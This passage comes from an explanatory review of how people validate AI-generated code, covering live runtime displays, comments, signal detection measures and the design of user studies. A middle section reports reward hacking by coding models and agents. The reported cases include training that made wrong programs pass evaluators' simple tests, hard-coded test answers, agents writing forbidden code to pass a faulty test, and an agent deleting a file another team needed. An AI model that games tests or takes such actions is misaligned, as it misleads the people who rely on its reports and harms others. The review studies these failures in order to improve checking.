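An easy check could also lead people to skip a better one. Suppose that someone can read a suggestion carefully in six minutes and find 80% of faults that way. The live display from the earlier example still takes one minute and reveals half of the faults. One suggestion in five is wrong, a missed fault costs an hour, and whether one check finds a fault doesn't affect whether the other does:

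| What the person does | Average checking time | Wrong code accepted | Total cost per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts without checking | 0 minutes | 20% | 12 minutes |
| Reads carefully | 6 minutes | 4% | 8.4 minutes |
| Uses only the display | 1 minute | 10% | 7 minutes |
| Uses the display, then reads if nothing looks wrong | 6.4 minutes | 2% | 7.6 minutes |

This person would read the code if they didn't have the display, but looking only at the display saves them the most time, and they then accept wrong code two and a half times as often. The same display halved over-reliance for the person who couldn't read code, so its effect depends on what people would have done without it.

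If a missed fault wasted two hours, using both checks would take the least total time, at 8.8 minutes per suggestion. But people may not count all the lost time when someone else has to deal with the fault. If a mistake wasted an hour of a programmer's time and a week of customers' time, the programmer would still have reason to stop after the quick check.

People seem to swap one check for another. LEAP's users spent less time in the suggestion panel when they had the live display. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' first experiment, students who had used the plain version then ran the finished code 3.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for those who had predicted values and 0.3 times for those who had written it from an outline. The researchers suggest that the latter two groups had already run the code while using the technique. If so, they may have lost nothing by running it less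 afterwards.

Neither experiment could show whether this kind of swap does harm. LEAP's test string exposed the fault in how the code handled ties, and the finished code in the other experiment had no faults. A fair test would include suggestions with faults that people could find by reading carefully but not by looking at the display.

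## When does running the code mislead?

A program can return the right answer by luck, as the two faulty programs for the earlier two-letter task sometimes do. When pairs tie, one returns the first in the string and the other the last, instead of the first in the alphabet. The right answer for all four of these inputs is ag:

| Input | Tied pairs, in order | First pair wins | Last pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|
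| agagct | none | ag | ag |
| ctagctag | ct, ta, ag | ct (wrong) | ag |
| agctagct | ag, gc, ct | ag | ct (wrong) |
| cagt | ca, ag, gt | ca (wrong) | gt (wrong) |

Three tied pairs can appear in six orders, and the alphabetically first pair comes last in two of them. If every order is equally likely, the "last pair wins" program has a one in three chance of passing a test with a three-way tie, and a one in nine chance of passing two such tests. Strings without a tie never expose the fault, however many are run.

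Inputs chosen at random are a slow way to find a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects one input in a hundred:

```
chance of missing it = 0.99 ^ number of random tests

 10 tests: 0.90
299 tests: 0.05
```

A well-chosen input can reveal far more. The four-letter string "cagt" exposes both faulty programs because the right pair is neither the first nor the last. But a person has to know that ties matter to think of this input.

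### What a run cannot show

A program's behaviour can depend on the date, the files on the computer or what other users are doing at the same time, as well as on the input a person types, so a run tests the program only under the conditions at that time.

Some security faults also stay hidden until someone tries a particular input. Suppose a web page looks up customers by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a database command. It works for "Smith", but an attacker can type text that the database treats as part of the command, and may be able to read every customer's record. Attackers look for such text, though ordinary users might never type it. Other security faults, like the weakly protected passwords in the HiLDe experiment, don't change the output for any input.

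Running code also shows you little about how hard it will be to change. A shop's program might repeat the tax rate in nine places and still calculate every bill correctly. When the rate changes, somebody has to find all nine, and a bill will be wrong if they miss one.

Finally, the person may expect the wrong answer. Someone who has forgotten the rule about ties will accept "ct" as the answer for "ctagctag" and reject a correct program. Even in a short task, half of the TiCoder users who had to supply the output for one list of numbers got it wrong.

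### Comments that seem to fit the output

Comments in the code can make a lucky result more convincing. Suppose the "last pair wins" program begins with a comment saying that it resolves ties alphabetically. On "ctagctag" it returns ag, which seems to confirm the comment, although the program never compares pairs alphabetically. A similar comment misled one of the LEAP participants who accepted wrong code.

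In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) tested how comments affect people's use of AI-generated code. Their 173 participants, mostly IT professionals and students, first tried to solve a short JavaScript problem alone. They then received a solution from ChatGPT, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. They could run their code on their own inputs and on ten hidden tests. The researchers measured how similar each person's final program was to the AI's, ignoring comments.

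People who received comments used more of the AI's code (p = 0.027). The difference was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on expertise. They suggest that comments make code easier to understand, and that experts may also take them as a sign of quality. They cite an experiment by Börstler and Paech in which even poor comments made code seem easier to understand.

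All the AI's solutions were correct, so participants who copied them were making a good choice. The experiment therefore shows that comments increase adoption, but not that they increase over-reliance. Li and colleagues recommend that assistants include comments to encourage adoption. That would help when the code is right, but could do harm when the code is wrong and the comment describes what the code should have done.

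### What happens when training rewards the usual checks?

The wrong programs described so far passed their tests by chance. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found, in an experiment with human evaluators, that training can make wrong programs pass tests much more often. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually train the model on an automatic score that imitates them.

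For programming, the researchers based this score on how people checked code in a pilot study. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, meaning the two its programs had passed most often before this training. The score agreed with people's judgements (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

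The model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It wrote Python solutions to difficult puzzles from the APPS collection. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of a puzzle's tests, an average of 34 per puzzle.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs that the model had written before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program, could write their own tests and run the code, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know which version of the model had written a program, and nobody saw the same puzzle twice.

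| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that people judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that the evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The false positive rate, in the second row, rose by 18.3 points. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on the later programs, though with so few people the average increase was only just significant (p = 0.049).

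The model didn't need any intention to deceive for this to happen. The reward was the same for a correct program as for a wrong one that passed the two tests. On hard puzzles, a program that handles only the simple cases may be much easier to write, so training can produce more of those without producing more correct ones. Here is an invented example with 100 programs:

| | Before training | After training |
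|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong, but passes simple tests | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong, and fails simple tests | 40 | 10 |

A person who accepts every program that passes simple tests will accept 20 of the 60 wrong programs before the model is trained and 50 of the 60 afterwards. The person checks just as carefully both times, but training has removed most of the faults that the tests used to catch.

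The evaluators' notes and tests fit this explanation. Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen them. On one puzzle, the program written after the training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the evaluator tried. The program written before the training passed 58.3% of the full set, and the evaluator caught its fault.

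Reading the code became harder too. The later programs had more tangled loops and conditions and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces that a reader can check separately. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One puzzle asked whether a ticket clerk who starts with no cash can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier program checked the banknotes of the two previous people even when there weren't two, and evaluators spotted this easily. The later program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote.

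Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for passing all of a puzzle's tests. Its programs became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. This suggests that the main problem was the gap between the reward and what people wanted, and that training on more thorough tests can reduce it.

The effect probably isn't the same size in the assistants of 2026, because the model was small, the programs were solutions to puzzles, and few developers would reward a coding model for passing only two simple tests. The researchers had also dismissed candidates whose own tests were badly wrong, for example because the input was in the wrong format, so the results don't cover people who make such mistakes. But any reward based on a limited set of checks can still go to programs that pass those checks and fail elsewhere.

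### Do current models do this?

Researchers call this behaviour *reward hacking*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The table at the start of this section makes reward hacking easy because all four inputs have the same right answer. A program that ignored its input and always returned "ag" would pass every test.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls a milder form "visible-test overfitting", where an agent shapes the program around the tests it can see. In one case, an agent working on a date library noticed which settings the tests used and wrote a special branch for them, so the code may fail with other settings.

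Large programs give agents more room for this. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 jobs, from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature separately. *SpecBench* then ran hidden tests that used the same features together, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might separately cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test might do all three in one query.

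Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. With the coding agent Claude Code, the pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap was 21 points among jobs that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among those that needed more than 25,000. A 100-point gap means that a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

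Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. They found deliberate shortcuts, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and looked up the answers. But an agent can also build each feature honestly and fail to make them work together. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to accept the program, because in both cases the passed tests make the program look better than it is.

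Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures cheating more directly. It records the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Here are some of the 20 models it covers:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
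| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, although the individual figures are imprecise. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan says it paid for these tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

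Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than passing tests with wrong code. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Someone who checked only the amount of free space would have thought the job went well. These rates therefore don't measure how often an agent's code is wrong, or how often it would fool a person.

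Current models can also respond badly when the test itself is wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which correct code would fail one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead. Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% broke the rule when working alone. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 in a similar group without that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases even after seeing that a teammate's forbidden code had been accepted.

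This makes a person's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose someone forgets the rule about ties and gives an agent a test that expects ct from "ctagctag". A good agent would point out that the test contradicts the request. Another might change a correct program until it returned ct, and the person would see their test pass.

### Checks that are harder to pass by luck

One remedy is to test each rule in the request with an input whose answer would change if the program ignored that rule. The inputs should also have different right answers, since a program that always returns "ag" would pass a set of tests where the right answer is always "ag". For larger programs, the hidden tests in Zhao and colleagues' study suggest trying several features together.

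Such inputs take more thought than the simple ones that Wen and colleagues' evaluators preferred. The researchers did not test whether asking for harder inputs would have lowered the false positive rate. Doing so probably would have helped evaluators catch programs that handled only simple cases, but ten minutes may not be long enough to work out the right answer to a complicated puzzle by hand.

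Another remedy is to take some tests from a source the agent has not seen. A person could work out a few answers before looking at the program's output, or compare the results with those of an older program they trust. If they keep these tests hidden, the agent can't fit its code to them. Once they paste a failed test into the chat and ask for a repair, that test becomes much weaker evidence about the next version, so they need another one. Tests from a second AI model are less independent than they seem if both models misread the request in the same way.

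Hidden tests don't always add much. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. An AI model that read the agents' work was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results, because an answer copied into a short program is obvious to anyone who reads it, while a failure between two parts of a large program may be hard to see without running them together.

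Reading the code therefore remains useful even when running it is easy. A person who reads `return "ag"` knows that the program is wrong, however many tests it has passed. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 forbidden solutions, though this figure doesn't show how often it would reject honest code. Efroni warns, however, that people and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. Wen and colleagues' results show that training can make wrong code both harder to read and more likely to pass tests.

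A live display might make some of these faults easier to notice, as it could with the "last pair wins" program. A program that always returns "ag" would have no pair counts to show, which should look suspicious. Wen and colleagues did not test such a display, so we don't know whether it would have helped their evaluators with the longer, more tangled programs that misled them.

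## How well do the studies measure validation?

A person can score higher at validation just by accepting more code. Suppose that two programmers, Ana and Ben, judge the same programs:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 40% | 57% |
| Judged correctly, if three quarters of the programs are right | 75% | 78% |
| Judged correctly, if half of the programs are right | 70% | 66.5% |

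People who tend to accept code will score higher than people who tend to reject it if most of the programs in a study are right, and lower if most are wrong. An interface that only made people more likely to accept code would therefore seem to improve validation in a study where most of the code was right.

### Separating judgement from willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two things. Imagine that every program gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right programs tend to give a better impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap. The person accepts any program whose impression is above some threshold. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong programs, in standard deviations:

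```
d′ = z(share of right code accepted) - z(share of wrong code accepted)

Ana:  z(0.80) - z(0.40) = 0.84 - (-0.25) = 1.1
Ben:  z(0.90) - z(0.57) = 1.28 - 0.18    = 1.1
```

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell right code from wrong. Ana and Ben are equally good at telling them apart, but Ben has a lower threshold. The calculation assumes that impressions of right and wrong programs vary equally. If they don't, a change of threshold can look like a small change in d′.

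In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct statements about a function's behaviour and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, a d′ of only about 0.6.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a change in threshold that an overall score would have missed. Their 290 participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly across versions of the task. But people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, and those who also saw explanations needed the least. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different.

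A lower threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. Benk and Miller's participants were very reluctant to say yes when they had no AI, so some of the change may have been for the better. The best threshold depends on how common wrong code is and what each kind of mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for people checking AI output, which for code becomes:

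```
Reject the code if what you have seen is more than B times
as likely from wrong code as from right code.

B = (share right / share wrong) x (cost of rejecting right code / cost of accepting wrong code)
```

Suppose that accepting wrong code is four times as bad as rejecting right code. If one program in five is wrong, B is 4 × 1/4 = 1. If one in 50 is wrong, B is 49 × 1/4, or about 12, so a person should need much stronger evidence before rejecting a program. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that following more AI advice in general helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. Researchers should therefore report d′ and the threshold separately.

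Neither of the main experiments on code can separately measure how often people accept wrong code and how often they reject right code. In LEAP's two-letter task, none of the suggestions was right, so nobody had the chance to accept right code. In the TiCoder study, the original list always contained exactly one right suggestion, so anyone who chose a wrong one also passed over the right one. The study didn't test whether people would reject a list with no right suggestion. Showing programs one at a time and asking for a yes or no to each would give both rates.

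Each person also has to judge enough programs. Someone who judges five right and five wrong programs without a mistake has an infinite d′. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction, which adds half to each count and one to each total. The shares become 5.5/6 and 0.5/6, giving a d′ of 2.8. With 20 programs of each kind, a perfect scorer would get 4.0, so people's scores are comparable only if they judged the same number of programs.

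The usual measures of reliance on AI are hard to apply to code. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first made their own decision, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Researchers can then count how often people switched to good advice or resisted bad advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that these counts can't measure reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start. Someone who asks an assistant for a program usually has no program of their own, so researchers have no first decision to record.

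Researchers can more easily record how people checked the code. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking behavior such as how often people click on a chatbot's sources, because someone who relies heavily on an AI and rarely checks it may be over-relying even when the usual measures show no problem. For code, researchers could log which inputs a person tried and which runtime values they opened. This would distinguish a person who accepted correct code after testing it from one who accepted it untested and happened to be right.

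### What can a small study detect?

An experiment the size of LEAP's would usually fail to detect even a very useful live display. LEAP compared eight people who had the display with nine who didn't. Even if nobody with the display failed a task, five of the nine without it had to fail for p to be below 0.05. If one person in three really does fail without the display, and the display prevents every failure, five or more of the nine will fail only 14% of the time. If the display instead cuts failures to one in ten, the chance of a significant result is about 8%.

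The chance of detecting a real effect is called a study's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The standard formula gives the number of people needed to detect a fall in failures from 33% to 10%:

```
p1 = 0.33, p2 = 0.10, average p = 0.215

n per group = [1.96 x √(2p(1 - p)) + 0.84 x √(p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2))]² / (p1 - p2)²
            = [1.14 + 0.47]² / 0.23²
            = 49
```

That is about 50 people per group, or nearer 57 with Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious.

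Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With groups of eight and nine people, the smallest significant result is none of the eight against five of the nine, a difference of 56 percentage points. If the true difference is 23 points, any significant result will greatly overstate it. The TiCoder study had 15 people, so its 44-point gain in accuracy from yes/no questions may well be an overestimate too.

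Having each person judge more programs helps, but less than adding people, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each person judges ten wrong programs and the correlation between those judgements is 0.1, a study needs 1.9 times as many judgements as it would if they were independent.

The number of different programs also matters. LEAP's accuracy results come from two tasks and TiCoder's from three, so one unusual fault could have a large effect. Kaufman and colleagues used 26 functions, and their analysis allowed for some functions being harder than others. Even a few dozen programs leave a lot of uncertainty. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers that included 35 correct patches, a reviewer that rejected three of the 35 could have a true rate of wrong rejections anywhere from 2% to 23%.

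### What do workload ratings measure?

*Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that almost a tenth of the 2024 papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, used NASA-TLX, a mental workload questionnaire. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how CHI papers measure mental workload and found severe problems.

Researchers keep changing the questionnaire, so the scores from LEAP and TiCoder can't be compared. LEAP's participants rated five items from 1 to 7. TiCoder's participants rated five items, including stress and confidence, on a 20-point scale, and Fakhoury and colleagues added up the ratings without weighting them.

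The original NASA-TLX questionnaire weights each item by how much it contributed to that person's workload. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) asked people to use NASA-TLX to rate a short task and then to rate the questionnaire itself. Among the seven people who completed the full version, the average workload of the task was 65 with the weights and 52 without them. Leaving out the weights can therefore change the result, though seven people are too few to show how large the difference usually is. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo also suspect that the performance item confuses people, because it runs from "good" to "poor" while the others run from "low" to "high".

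People give these ratings after the task, so the ratings cover everything they did. In LEAP's two-letter task, that included repairing the code as well as validating it. Researchers could separate the two by asking for a rating as soon as the person has decided whether the code is right.

### Who took part, and under what conditions?

Fifteen of LEAP's 17 participants were students. This may matter little, since Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience or skill in Python predicted how accurately people judged, although all their material fitted into a single short function. Experience may help more in a large project, where a programmer has to know what else depends on the code. Research on AI advice also relies heavily on novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review.

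Several other conditions make the results harder to apply to ordinary work:

- **Someone else's request.** Fixed suggestions ensure that everyone judges the same code, but participants also have to work out what the researchers wanted. A wrong answer may mean that they misunderstood the task, not the code.
- **Time limits.** LEAP allowed ten minutes per task and TiCoder 15. A limit turns slow checking into a failure. Researchers could ask people who run out of time how likely they think it is that the code is right, which would show what they had learned so far.
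- **Weak alternatives.** LEAP's Run button, TiCoder's plain list and the plain agent in the Pista study all offered less help than many people already have. In 2026, a fair comparison would be with an assistant that runs its own code and writes tests.
- **Little practice.** One LEAP participant, P4, expected to preview suggestions sooner if they used the tool again. Habits can also get worse. Benk and Miller's participants lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the next ten if they received plain recommendations or recommendations with explanations.

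The designers of LEAP, TiCoder and Pista also ran the experiments on them, and had reasons to hope for good results. Participants may want to please them, especially when answering questions about workload or usefulness. Some evidence suggests that expectations alone have little effect. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that a label saying AI was supporting them led people to expect to do better at a mouse task, but did not improve their results. Talking to a tool's designer over a video call could influence participants more than a label does.

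Study designers also make judgements when they score the results. Ferdowsi and colleagues scored LEAP's participants from video recordings, so the scorers could see who had the live display. A scorer who read only a transcript of what each participant said, with mentions of the display removed, would be less likely to favour one group.

### Old models and rare errors

LEAP's suggestions came partly from text-davinci-003, and TiCoder's wrong suggestions came from GPT-3.5. These experiments can still show how hard it is to see a particular fault, but current models may make different faults and make fewer simple ones.

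When Peh and colleagues designed a test of how well people work with AI, they had to use a separate program to insert errors into the model's draft so they could test whether people caught mistakes. In about 700 trial runs, the current model they used got a multi-step calculation right every time, noticed when two figures conflicted, and corrected all the errors in a draft when it had the source. It also refused to state a falsehood on request.

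Rarer errors make studies much larger if participants see suggestions as they come. The formula above gives the number of wrong programs that each group has to judge. Dividing by the share of programs that are wrong gives the total:

| Wrong code accepted falls from | Wrong programs judged per group | All programs, if 1 in 5 is wrong | All programs, if 1 in 50 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% to 10% | 49 | 245 | 2,450 |
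| 33% to 20% | 180 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | 1,940 | 19,400 |

The last row shows what could happen with subtler errors, which people miss more often and an interface might do less to reveal. Researchers can avoid these totals by including wrong programs more often than people normally meet them. But participants who keep finding faults will probably become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the study would measure their d′ more accurately than their everyday threshold.

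How subtle the errors are also affects whether checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example with one wrong suggestion in 50, a check that reveals half of the faults saves 36 seconds on average. If the faults are subtler and it reveals only one in ten, it saves about seven seconds. But a subtle fault may go unnoticed for longer and do more damage. If each fault wastes ten hours instead of one, a check that reveals one in ten saves 72 seconds.

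### A better study

A better experiment would randomly assign people to a current assistant with its usual tools or to the same assistant with a live display. They would use their assigned version for their own work for several weeks, so that the novelty of the display wore off. During that time, each person would also judge 20 programs, half of which the researchers knew to be correct and half incorrect. At ten minutes per program, the judging would take each person a little over three hours.

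With 40 people in each group, each group would make 400 judgements of wrong programs. Because one person's judgements tend to be similar, these would be equivalent to about 210 independent judgements, using the same adjustment as before. That would be enough to detect a fall in over-reliance from 33% to 20%, but not from 60% to 50%.

The wrong programs should contain mistakes that current models made, because inserted errors may be easier or harder to see than real ones. The large jobs that Zhao and colleagues gave to coding agents would be a good source, since many of the resulting programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Researchers would need to cut these programs down to pieces that a person could judge in ten minutes.

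Researchers studying validation need to check carefully which programs are correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on benchmarks whose labels the researchers had audited. When asked for a simple verdict, the reviewers rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 41.9% under the original scoring. Even after the audit, many of these rejected programs turned out to be faulty. People in a validation study could likewise lose marks for noticing a fault that the researchers had missed, so researchers should recheck any program labelled correct that several participants reject.

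Finally, the researchers should preregister the study by publishing their main measure, sample size and analysis before collecting data. In LEAP, p is 0.206 for each task separately but about 0.03 for the number of people who failed at least one task, and preregistering the main measure would have settled which result counted. Kaufman and colleagues preregistered their predictions about comments, and those predictions turned out to be wrong. They noticed people's difficulty with incorrect statements only after starting the analysis, and they describe that part as more exploratory. Määttä and colleagues published their interview plan in advance, but nobody appears to have done the same for an experiment on live displays and AI-generated code.
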